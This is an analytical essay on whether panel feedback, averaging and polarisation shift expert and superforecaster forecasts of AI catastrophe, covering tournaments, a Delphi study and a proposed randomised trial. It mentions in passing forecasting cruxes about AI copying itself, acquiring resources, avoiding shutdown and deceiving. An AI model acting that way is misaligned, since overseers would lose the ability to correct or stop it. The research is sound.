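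The gap between the two groups' medians narrowed on every measure. Simple averaging explains the experts' movement but not the superforecasters'. If each group's median had moved 30% of the way to the other's in log-odds, a plausible weight for people who see an average, the experts would have finished at 2.9%, almost exactly where they did. The superforecasters would have risen to 1.1%, but they fell to 0.38%, moving slightly away from the experts who were trying to persuade them.

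Whether this was group polarisation depends on the reference point. Both groups started far below 50% and moved further down, so they polarised if the reference point is 50%. If it lies between the two groups' first medians, the superforecasters polarised by moving away from it, while the experts moved toward it.

Polarisation was most likely in the second stage, when people worked only with members of their own group. Comparing the first and final medians can't detect it. The table would look the same if discussion among the experts had raised their median from 6% to 8% before it fell to 3% in the mixed teams.

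A general downward drift would explain the superforecasters' estimates better than averaging or polarisation away from a point between the groups. Karger suggests that news about growing attention to AI safety may have made the experts less worried, and the same news could have affected the superforecasters. Participants may also have thought of more obstacles to AI killing everyone over time, much as the Mannheim students became more pessimistic about their risky options by listing what could go wrong.

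The superforecasters' estimates fell by 0.28 in log-odds, and the experts' fell by 0.72. If the superforecasters' whole fall came from a drift that lowered both groups equally, that drift would account for nearly two-fifths of the experts' fall. The rest could be the superforecasters' influence. But the superforecasters are a poor control group because they were reading the experts' arguments during the same months.

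### Dropout and the form of the question

According to a commenter on the institute's announcement of the results, 19% of superforecasters and 51% of experts dropped out. The experts' dropout could have halved their median without anyone changing their forecast. For example, if seven experts start at 1, 2, 3, 6, 10, 20 and 30%, their median is 6%, but it falls to 3% if the two at 10% and 20% leave. Dropout could equally have hidden a larger fall if the people who left were mostly the less worried ones.

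The wording of a question can change forecasts far more than months of argument. The institute also surveyed several hundred members of the public, whose median for AI extinction by 2100 was 2%. It then asked the same people again, showing them eight or ten unlikely events with their true probabilities. The median fell to 1 in 30 million, a drop of about 13 in log-odds. In later work, when the researchers removed the lowest of these reference probabilities, several people chose the lowest one left.

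Karger isn't sure whether such answers are badly calibrated or just a way of saying "very unlikely". The institute had not tried this on experts or superforecasters by the time of the interview. Both groups are probably less suggestible than the public because they have more practice with the topic or with probabilities. Still, a feedback sheet that lists other people's tiny probabilities gives members reference numbers, so some of the change in their estimates could come from learning what small numbers look like, without any change in their beliefs about AI.

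### Why so few people changed their minds

The full report, Karger (2023), *Forecasting existential risks*, describes the convergence as minimal. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* adds that few minds changed even among the most active participants, who had money to gain from persuading others, so a lack of effort can't fully explain the minimal convergence.

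In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest that participants looked for evidence that confirmed what they already thought, and did so more when their forecasts would not soon be proved wrong. In support, they report that people strongly worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run.

Forecasters who make ordinary short-range forecasts and alarming long-range ones may also be sincere. Karger points out in the interview that a flat line and an exponential curve look alike near the start. Someone who expects the danger from AI to rise quickly, but only after some decades, would make forecasts like these.

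Karger and colleagues also found that the people most worried about AI overestimated other participants' long-range forecasts. A histogram of those forecasts would correct that mistake. It might also lower the worried participants' own forecasts, if they had been relying on agreement that didn't exist, but we can't isolate this effect in the tournament because participants saw so much other information.

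Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, wrote that the discussion was spread too thinly over 59 questions. The organisers asked people to concentrate on at least 15, but he would have preferred to settle a few central ones, such as how suddenly AI would go from human to superhuman ability. He thought the discussion had mostly stopped being productive after a couple of weeks, although it went on for nearly three months.

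McCluskey's main success was with a superforecaster who doubted that an AI could ever understand causality. McCluskey pointed him to Judea Pearl's work, and he came to think the problem might be solvable. The superforecaster probably had other objections that he never got around to describing. Many other superforecasters suspected that recent progress was the usual hype, and McCluskey couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed.

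Other participants complained that most of their dozen or so teammates were anonymous usernames, that replies often took more than a week, and that colleagues' notes were hasty and hard to follow. One participant suspected that strong team identities had made people stubborn. If so, starting experts and superforecasters in separate teams may have made mixing them later less effective.

Some arguments were about whose numbers to trust. Karger recalls an expert who based a forecast on a book by the philosopher Toby Ord, and a superforecaster who replied that the book was one philosopher's opinion, not evidence. Such exchanges resemble a Delphi round with a very small panel, in which one member sees another person's number and gives it no weight.

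### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried experts

The institute addressed several of these complaints in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. This follow-up had only 22 participants and one subject, the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe before 2100. Existential catastrophe meant extinction or a permanent collapse, such as a population below one million for at least a million years.

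The organisers chose people who disagreed. Nine of the eleven sceptics were superforecasters and the other two were domain experts. The eleven concerned participants were all domain experts, whom the organisers found through the effective altruism movement and the staff of Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project. For eight weeks, both groups read background material, wrote forecasts, argued online and held video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

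| | First median | Final median | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | −0.29 |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | +0.18 |
| Gap in percentage points | 24.9 | 19.9 | |
| Gap in log-odds | 5.8 | 5.3 | |

The sceptics' forecast rose by a fifth, from 0.10% to 0.12%. In log-odds, they moved almost two-thirds as far as the concerned group, although only the concerned group seems to have moved when the change is measured in percentage points.

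The two medians moved towards each other, as simple averaging predicts, but only slightly. In log-odds, the concerned group's median moved 5% of the way to the sceptics' median, and the sceptics' moved 3% of the way to the concerned group's. People in the online trivia experiments typically moved about 30% of the way at each revision.

Neither kind of polarisation fits these results. The camps moved slightly closer together, and the sceptics, who already thought extinction as unlikely as anyone reasonably could, raised their estimates slightly.

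Even this small change may have had little to do with the eight weeks of discussion. Many participants did not attribute their revisions to arguments they had heard in the project. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts, three said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4.

### What the two camps disagreed about

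Poor communication doesn't seem to explain the disagreement, since each side could summarise the other's arguments well, both during the project and in later surveys. Karger sees no sign that 1,000 hours would have produced agreement when 50 to 100 had not.

The participants also looked for cruxes, questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their forecasts for 2100. One of the best was whether an independent testing organisation would conclude that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The researchers calculated that the answer would be expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents by about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

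The sceptics' answers help explain why this figure is so small. They would raise their forecast from 0.1% to 1% if the organisation reached that conclusion, but they gave this only about a 1% chance. Weighted by that probability, the increase was just 0.009 percentage points.

Much of the disagreement was about timing. Both groups thought it very likely that AI would outperform humans in at least 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 (90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned). When asked about the next thousand years, and about a wider set of disasters including a halving of the population and very low wellbeing, the sceptics gave a median of 30% and the concerned group 40%. Asking only about extinction by 2100 would have shown a 250-fold difference between the groups, without showing that they largely shared the same long-term worry.

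The rest of the disagreement seems to come from more general beliefs. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and distrusted arguments with many steps. The concerned participants started from the fate of large mammals after humans arrived on their continents. In the earlier tournament, people who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear war and pathogens, which suggests that some of the difference is not specific to AI.

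These findings fit persuasive arguments theory fairly well, because participants who already knew the main arguments on both sides would have had little reason to revise. The theory explains the tournament less well. According to Astral Codex Ten, many of the tournament's participants had probably never heard the arguments for AI extinction before, yet the superforecasters' median fell.

For both groups, one highly informative question was whether their peers would change their minds about AI risk. The researchers thought this was mainly because people would assume that trusted colleagues had learned something important, although a wish to fit in could have the same effect. If an organiser prints a separate median for each camp, people who barely respond to the other camp's numbers may therefore respond a good deal to a change in their own camp's median.

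### Why neither study isolates the aggregate

Neither study shows how participants would have responded to a median or histogram alone, because they received numbers and reasons together. An expert who lowered a forecast from 6% to 3% may have been following the superforecasters' numbers or accepting their arguments.

Neither study had a control group that simply forecast again without feedback or discussion, so fresh news, second thoughts or regression to the mean could have caused the changes. The news between the two studies was unusually eventful. ChatGPT appeared a month after tournament participants stopped updating on 31 October 2022, and GPT-4 came out shortly before the follow-up began. Besides giving feedback, the tournament offered prizes for persuasion and for predicting other people's forecasts, and half the experts dropped out before it ended.

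The small movements are some evidence that a median doesn't strongly pull people with settled views about AI, since a strong pull should have shown up even in these untidy designs unless something else cancelled it. The superforecasters saw the experts' much higher numbers for months and finished with lower estimates than they started with. A median shown without arguments might have influenced them more, because sceptics would have had no arguments to reject, but it would also have given them less reason to move.

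Scott Alexander wrote on Astral Codex Ten that he put the risk of AI extinction at 33% before he saw the tournament's results, and reluctantly lowered it to between 20% and 25% afterwards. He was tempted to move further towards the experts' and superforecasters' numbers, but held back because he thought their arguments, as McCluskey described them, were poor. He is only one person and wasn't in the tournament, but learning the forecasters' reasons made the aggregate less persuasive to him.

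### The AI forecasts that have come due

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both groups had underestimated AI progress. The table gives the probability each group assigned to the actual outcome on four measures: three test sets for language models and the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025.

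| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts did better on all four, but the outcomes are closely related, so they provide much less evidence than four independent tests would. On green technology, forecasters made the opposite mistake. The experts expected hydrogen from renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50.

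Across all 38 questions, the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found no difference in accuracy between the two groups. Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than simple rules that assumed no change or extended the current trend. The median of participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than the typical individual's, but it was still no more accurate than extending the trend.

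The correlations between forecasters' accuracy on the short-range questions and their estimates of long-term risks, including extinction, were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The organisers had hoped to use the short-range questions to judge whose long-range forecasts to trust, but so far they can't.

The AI results are some evidence that the experts understood the pace of AI progress better, but they don't show that the experts' 3% forecast was more accurate, because pace was only part of the disagreement. Both groups had expected advanced AI within decades. When superforecasters were asked to assume that human-level general AI would exist by 2070, their median for extinction by 2100 rose only to 1%, a third of the experts' unconditional figure.

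Waiting until 2100 won't settle the matter either, because humanity's survival would barely favour the superforecasters. A 0.38% forecast of extinction implies a 99.62% chance of survival, and a 3% forecast implies 97%, a ratio of 1.03. The next large group of questions resolves in 2030.

### A public event at Harvard

Arguments can move estimates of AI risk in a different audience. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed people at a book talk at Harvard University in March 2026. Nate Soares argued for about 13 minutes that advanced AI threatens everyone's survival. Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments he had collected beforehand, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

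About 180 people attended, and 89 answered the same anonymous questions before and after. Each chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, assuming that companies developed it largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. The mean, calculated from the midpoint of each range, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 35 people who changed their answer, 29 raised it and 6 lowered it.

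The jump in the median overstates the effect, because the median could only move by a whole range and most people did not change their estimates. The mean rose by about 0.26 in log-odds, roughly as much as the concerned group's median had fallen during the adversarial collaboration.

| Familiarity with the arguments before the event | People | Moved up | Moved down | Mean change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
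| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

People who said they knew least about the topic changed their estimates the most, which again fits the idea that new arguments cause the shift. Their starting estimates were no lower than anyone else's, so they didn't have more room to rise. However, the survey asked about familiarity only after the event, and hearing a surprising argument may have led some people to decide they had known less than they thought. The fall among experts comes from only two people.

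This was persuasion by a speaker. The audience did not see one another's answers between the surveys, so the result is not evidence about panel feedback or group polarisation. It would be a poor test of polarisation anyway, because the mean started almost exactly at 50% and the audience had no clear lean relative to the midpoint.

The audience was also unusual. Its members had chosen to attend a talk about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and half of those who arrived did not complete both surveys. Their first median estimate was about 50%. AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 had a median of 5%, though their question did not assume unimpeded development. An audience of superforecasters might have reacted as the tournament's superforecasters did.

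Soares also had a stake in the result because he was measuring the effect of his own talk, co-wrote the book, and is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns on this danger. Kestin, his co-author on the paper, moderated the talk. They acknowledge that attendees may have felt social pressure to report higher estimates, even anonymously. The survey can't separate that pressure from real persuasion because it had no comparison group that heard a different talk or answered twice without hearing one. Nobody asked the audience again weeks later to see whether the change had lasted.

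## AI risk panels that return statistics between rounds

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) ran a Delphi study that came closer to ordinary panel feedback than the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament did. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, they asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 risks, ranging from unfair discrimination to AI-assisted weapons. The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, and 214 experts (79%) completed all of them.

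For each risk, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years. They did this once for "business as usual", in which nobody adds new precautions specific to AI, and once for "pragmatic mitigations", in which organisations and governments make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. They also rated who was vulnerable to each risk and who was responsible for dealing with it. Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so the number of experts per risk ranged from 34 to 163.

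Under business as usual, the mean probability of catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity.

| Risk | Catastrophe by 2030, business as usual | 95% interval | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities (such as deception or weapons design) | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
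| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics (an AI race) | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | 5–10% |

### A broad definition of catastrophe

The Delphi study's 21.5% is not directly comparable with the 3% that AI experts in the tournament gave for extinction, because the study's definition of "catastrophe" was far broader. It covered more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something like democracy or privacy, so a financial crash that killed nobody could qualify.

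Even the tournament's "catastrophe" required about 800 million deaths, 800 times the Delphi study's threshold. Saeri and colleagues point out that the tournament's forecasts for 2030 were correspondingly lower, at 0.01% to 0.35%.

The financial threshold is also fairly close to losses that already occur. The team raised it from $10 billion during pilot testing because some of the risks already cost more than that each year. At least one expert seems to have had a different figure in mind, and justified a rating by saying that scams already exceed "the catastrophic $20B level", which isn't on the published scale.

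Adding the 18 probabilities also wouldn't give the chance of a catastrophe, because an AI-assisted bioweapon, for example, could count as both a dangerous capability and a weapon. Saeri and colleagues didn't ask for the probability that at least one catastrophe would happen.

Each figure is also a mean, which a few worried experts can raise considerably. If ten experts give a risk probabilities of 1, 2, 2, 3, 5, 5, 8, 14, 30 and 50%, the mean is 12% and the median is 5%. The risk then counts as one of those above 10%, although seven of the experts put it below 10%.

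### What the experts saw between rounds

The experts received histograms of the panel's numerical answers, anonymous comments from other experts, and summaries of those comments, so the feedback included more than the distribution of answers.

The published example of severity feedback is about AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones, a risk on which 125 experts claimed expertise. Under "Reasoning", the sheet gave 12 comments and a summary written by a language model. The summary began with experts who expected substantial to severe harm and mentioned those who doubted that AI has goals of its own only towards the end. This order may not have affected the experts' estimates, but there is no way to tell when everyone receives the same kind of summary.

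It is unclear whether experts saw feedback on severity in one round or two. In their methods section, Saeri and colleagues describe feedback in both the second and third rounds, with no exception for severity. But they label their example of vulnerability feedback "Rounds 2 and 3" and their example of severity feedback only "Round 3". In their list of design decisions, they explain the risk categories, the severity scale and the five-year horizon, but not why severity feedback would start a round later. If the labels are right, experts had only one chance to revise their probabilities of catastrophe after seeing the panel's.

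Some experts clearly revised other ratings. One raised their rating of AI users' vulnerability to "extremely vulnerable", and another decided "after further reflection" that governments and regulators were highly responsible for unequal performance across groups. But an expert who had rated every kind of organisation as at least highly vulnerable to false information wrote, "It may not be consensus, but I stand by my rating". Another objected to the median rating of users as highly vulnerable to security attacks, arguing that users suffer the consequences but are not themselves exposed to the attacks. A histogram could not have conveyed this objection, because it was about the meaning of the question.

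These comments show that experts looked at the feedback, but not how many changed their answers or in which direction. Saeri and colleagues chose the comments partly for clarity and variety, and those that mention changed ratings are about vulnerability and responsibility, not the probability of catastrophe.

The Delphi study's forms already contained each expert's earlier answers, which probably discouraged revision, as it did in Meijering and Tobi's trial. An expert who knew about eight risks, roughly the average, also had up to 224 ratings of vulnerability and responsibility to review, plus 80 percentages for severity. With that many answers to check, some experts may have left one unchanged simply because it was already there.

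### What the final figures leave open

Saeri and colleagues' main text gives the panel's final estimates without comparing them with earlier rounds. MIT FutureTech's interactive chart, *Severity × Likelihood*, also shows final-round results, labelled "Round 3 Data". MIT's *Delphi findings* describes several more charts, including one with a "Change" column that shows the difference between the two scenarios rather than between rounds.

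The final figures therefore can't show whether feedback raised or lowered the experts' estimates. A final mean of 21.5% could have risen from 15% or fallen from 30%. Saeri and colleagues have published their data, and other researchers could calculate the changes if the files include the answers from every round and link each anonymous expert's answers across rounds. They still wouldn't know how much of the change came from feedback, because the study had no control in which experts answered again without seeing it.

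Even a small effect of feedback could have changed the headline number. If the ten experts in the example above all moved 30% of the way towards their median of 5%, their mean would fall from 12% to 9.9%, and the risk would no longer count as above 10%. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that small changes in the severity scale could also move a risk across the 10% threshold, which they chose only as a convenient reference.

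The 95% intervals may also be too narrow. Saeri and colleagues calculated them by bootstrapping, which repeatedly resamples the experts' answers and normally treats them as independent, but the answers are no longer independent after feedback.

For vulnerability and responsibility, the team counted a rating as a consensus if at least 90% of experts were within one point of the median and more than 60% were exactly on it (the supplement gives the second figure as 50%). They considered this rule conservative and treated agreement that met it as genuine. But experts can meet it by converging after feedback, and it is easier to meet at the ends of the scale. At least half the experts must answer 5 for the median to be 5 out of 5, but the median can be 3 when far fewer than half answer 3. This probably partly explains why 81% of the "extremely vulnerable" ratings reached consensus, compared with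 14% of the "moderately vulnerable" ones.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, now also runs a standing panel. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), its first report, describes monthly surveys of experts and the general public about AI's capabilities, adoption and effects. The panel includes more than 330 experts and 60 superforecasters, according to the institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. Most of the surveys, called waves, contain new questions, whereas a Delphi panel answers the same questions again.

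The ninth wave, in May and June 2026, was about an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert's forecast depends heavily on how fast AI improves. AI is only a capable assistant in 2030 in the slow scenario, but matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks in the rapid one.

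| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Ratio | 12.5 | 5 | 5 |
| Difference in log-odds | 2.5 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

The institute describes this as roughly a fivefold increase in risk, which fits the two later dates but understates the difference by 2030.

In the same wave, forecasts of AI disasters varied greatly with how the question defined a disaster. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. Both groups gave far lower probabilities for the much larger catastrophe.

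This smaller event also allows a rough comparison with the Delphi study. The institute's experts thought that if such an event happened by 2050, there was a 25% chance it would happen by 2031. Multiplying that by their 62% forecast for 2050 gives about a 16% chance by 2031. The Delphi experts put the chance of a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities alone by 2030 at 21.5%, with the same financial threshold and a much higher threshold for deaths. They may therefore have been more worried than the institute's panel. But they could also count damage to democracy or privacy, and multiplying two medians gives only an approximate answer.

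### Feedback that members can look up

The institute publishes each wave's forecasts and an analysis of the reasons behind them, so members of its panel can read earlier results. It has also published one superforecaster's reasoning in detail. Its reports on the eighth and ninth waves do not mention any feedback inside the questionnaire, so it is unclear whether members see earlier results before they answer. Reading the published results is optional, and the members who do are probably those most interested in what others think.

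The eighth wave, in April and May 2026, repeated a question for the first time. In summer 2025, members had been asked how important AI would be by 2040 and had given a probability for each level of a scale. Level 7 is a technology of the decade (such as credit cards), level 8 a technology of the century (such as electricity) and level 9 a technology of the millennium (such as agriculture). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the responses of people who answered both times.

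| | Average level, 2025 | Average level, 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The gap between experts and superforecasters halved, from 0.36 to 0.17 levels, as we would expect if superforecasters had read the experts' forecasts and moved towards them. But the experts also moved up, away from both other groups, which averaging can't explain.

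Every group started above the middle of the scale and moved further up. Nine months of news about AI is a simpler explanation than group polarisation, which the shift would resemble if the middle of the scale were the reference point. The superforecasters may have moved more because they started lower and the news surprised them more. Individual members moved in both directions. Among the experts and superforecasters, 74% stayed within one level of their first answer, 15% raised their forecast by more than one level, and 11% lowered it by more than one.

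For some questions, members forecast the panel's own future views. In one, they estimated what share of members would say at the end of 2030 that the rapid scenario best matched AI's actual progress. The experts' average answer was 23%. The institute originally reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress. It later corrected the wording, according to a comment under *Introducing LEAP* (2025). The distinction matters because a member could be certain that progress will be moderate and still expect 23% of the others to call it rapid.

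When panel members are asked to predict how the panel will answer in 2030, a histogram of their current opinions about AI is direct evidence, so it could be quite reasonable for them to move their forecasts most of the way towards it. The same histogram is much weaker evidence about whether AI will kill 800 million people. Feedback could therefore make members better at predicting the panel without making them better at predicting AI.

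### Panels made of language models

Some researchers now simulate Delphi panels with language models. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) give each simulated expert a different professional persona and the same evidence. (This is Tobias Lorenz, not the Lorenz of the Zurich experiment.) The simulated experts produce estimates with reasons, and another model summarizes these for the next round. The summary contains statistics, the main arguments for higher and lower values, and the panel's points of agreement and disagreement.

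To test accuracy, Lorenz and Fritz asked their panels to predict how well AI systems had performed on three sets of cybersecurity tasks. The predictions of two leading models correlated at 0.91 to 0.98 with the real scores, but these tests used only one round, so the correlations don't measure the effect of feedback. Lorenz and Fritz used two rounds to reproduce two human studies of AI-enabled cyberattacks and one of rising sea levels, but they mainly compared simulated panels with human panels rather than first answers with second answers.

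In one of the cyberattack studies, the simulated and human panels differed systematically on a question about ransomware. Lorenz and Fritz read the models' reasons and traced the gap to an ambiguity in the question, and clearer instructions produced consistent estimates. Simulated panels could help organisers find badly worded questions before recruiting experts. They could also show cheaply how models respond to seeing a median, but people may respond very differently.

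### Why forecasts of AI catastrophe are a difficult case

Researchers usually judge feedback by whether it makes forecasts more accurate. Nobody can check this yet for forecasts of human extinction from AI by 2100, and even the Delphi study's five-year forecasts may be hard to score. People will find it difficult to agree on whether the world has suffered a "global loss of privacy", for example, or how much financial loss AI caused.

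Five years without a catastrophe would also be ambiguous evidence about the forecasts. Suppose that 18 risks each have exactly a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. If they are independent, the chance that none does is 0.9¹⁸, or about 15%, so the absence of a catastrophe would be fairly strong evidence against the forecasts. If they all happen together or not at all, the chance is 90%, and the absence would be hardly any evidence against them. Saeri and colleagues expect the risks to be correlated, but didn't measure by how much.

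Small probabilities cause problems both when organisers collect answers and when they average them. Unless the form accepted decimals, an expert in the Delphi study who thought a catastrophe had a 0.08% chance would have had to give it 0 or 1 of the 100 points. Rounding up would multiply the estimate by 12.5, and rounding down would leave it without finite log-odds. Experts may also have felt they should put at least a few points in each of the five boxes.

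Saeri and colleagues found experts through a database, recommendations from colleagues, professional networks and a self-nomination form. They acknowledge that volunteers may be more worried about AI than experts in general, and that people may be especially worried about the risks they specialise in. If so, feedback between rounds shows worried people how worried the other panellists are, which could raise or lower their estimates.

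### A trial that could settle the matter

A randomised trial could separate these effects without waiting for a catastrophe. Working alone, panel members would first forecast the same AI risks and give a reason for each answer. The organisers would then randomly assign them to four groups, and all members would answer again two weeks later.

| Group | What members see before answering again | What the group reveals |
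|---|---|---|
| Repeat-only | Nothing | The effect of second thoughts, news and regression to the mean |
| Median | The panel's median | The effect of a single number, compared with repeat-only |
| Histogram | A histogram with the median marked | The effect of seeing the spread, compared with the median alone |
| Histogram with reasons | The same histogram and every distinct reason, printed once | The effect of reasons, compared with the histogram alone |

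All the feedback would come from the full panel's first answers, so the three groups with feedback would see the same median. Because the feedback sheet would be fixed, members wouldn't influence each other after the first round if they didn't talk. Each person's revision would then count as separate evidence, so the organisers wouldn't need dozens of panels.

The form should ask for small probabilities as frequencies, such as "1 in 5,000", and researchers should analyse the answers in log-odds. They could fit a line like this for each group:

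second answer − first answer = a + w × (median − first answer)

Here w is the revision weight, and a is the average change for someone whose first answer was exactly the median. That person has no gap to close, so movement towards the median can't explain a change in their answer. For the repeat-only group, the researchers would use the same median even though its members never saw it. The estimate of polarisation is then:

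polarisation = d × (a with feedback − a in the repeat-only group)

The sign d is +1 if the panel's first-round median is above the reference point and −1 if it is below. For a panel recruited for its concern about AI, the reference point could be the median of randomly chosen AI researchers who answered the same question. The panel's organizers would publish the reference point before the first round.

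Suppose that the panel's median is 5%, the reference point is 2% and the trial produces these invented results:

| Group | w | a | Average second answer of members who started at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat-only | 0.10 | −0.05 | 4.8% |
| Median | 0.30 | −0.05 | 4.8% |
| Histogram | 0.20 | −0.05 | 4.8% |
| Histogram with reasons | 0.25 | +0.20 | 6.0% |

Members converged more with each of the three kinds of feedback than with repetition, but only reasons produced polarisation. The polarisation score for reasons was 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.25. The averages in the last column are converted back from log-odds.

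A single straight line could be misleading if members move in percentage points. Suppose two members see a median of 10% and each moves 30% of the way toward it in percentage points. The member who started at 0.1% closes almost three-quarters of the gap in log-odds, while the member who started at 50% closes less than a quarter. The researchers should therefore estimate w separately for members above and below the median.

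The trial would need to be fairly large. A standard approximation for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between two groups is:

people per group = 16 × (standard deviation of the changes / difference)²

If individual changes have a standard deviation of 1 in log-odds, detecting a difference of 0.25 takes 256 people in each of four groups, or about 1,000 in total. A panel of 272, as in the Delphi study, would have 68 per group and could reliably detect only differences of about 0.5 or more (a factor of 1.6 in the odds). A panel that size would probably have detected a change as large as the fall in the tournament experts' median (0.72), but could easily have missed one as small as the fall in the superforecasters' median (0.28).

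Asking each expert several questions would help. The Delphi had 2,296 expert-risk pairs in which the expert claimed expertise in the risk, and the organisers could have randomly assigned feedback to each pair separately. One expert might then see a median for cyberattacks, nothing for privacy and a histogram with reasons for misinformation. However, answers from the same expert are not independent, and reasons about one risk may affect forecasts of another, so giving each person only one kind of feedback is cleaner if there are enough people.

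Organisers would need to have all groups answer on the same days and use the same form. Close colleagues should be in the same group, since they may compare notes. The organisers should also report how many people drop out of each group, in case some kinds of feedback drive members away.

To distinguish polarisation from a general drift, the trial should include panels that start on opposite sides of the reference point, perhaps AI safety specialists and superforecasters.

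It should also include some short-range questions that researchers can score. In the ninth wave, for example, the institute's experts forecast the cybercrime losses that the FBI would report for 2026. Their median forecast was $25 billion if AI progress is slow and $31 billion if it is rapid. If feedback made forecasts of such losses worse, that would be a reason to worry about its effect on forecasts of extinction, although an improvement would not prove that feedback improves those forecasts too.

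The institute's standing panel would be a good choice for a first experiment, since it already repeats questions and has about 390 experts and superforecasters, enough to detect a difference of about 0.4 in log-odds on one question. The institute would only have to assign the feedback at random and wait to publish the first answers until members had given their second.
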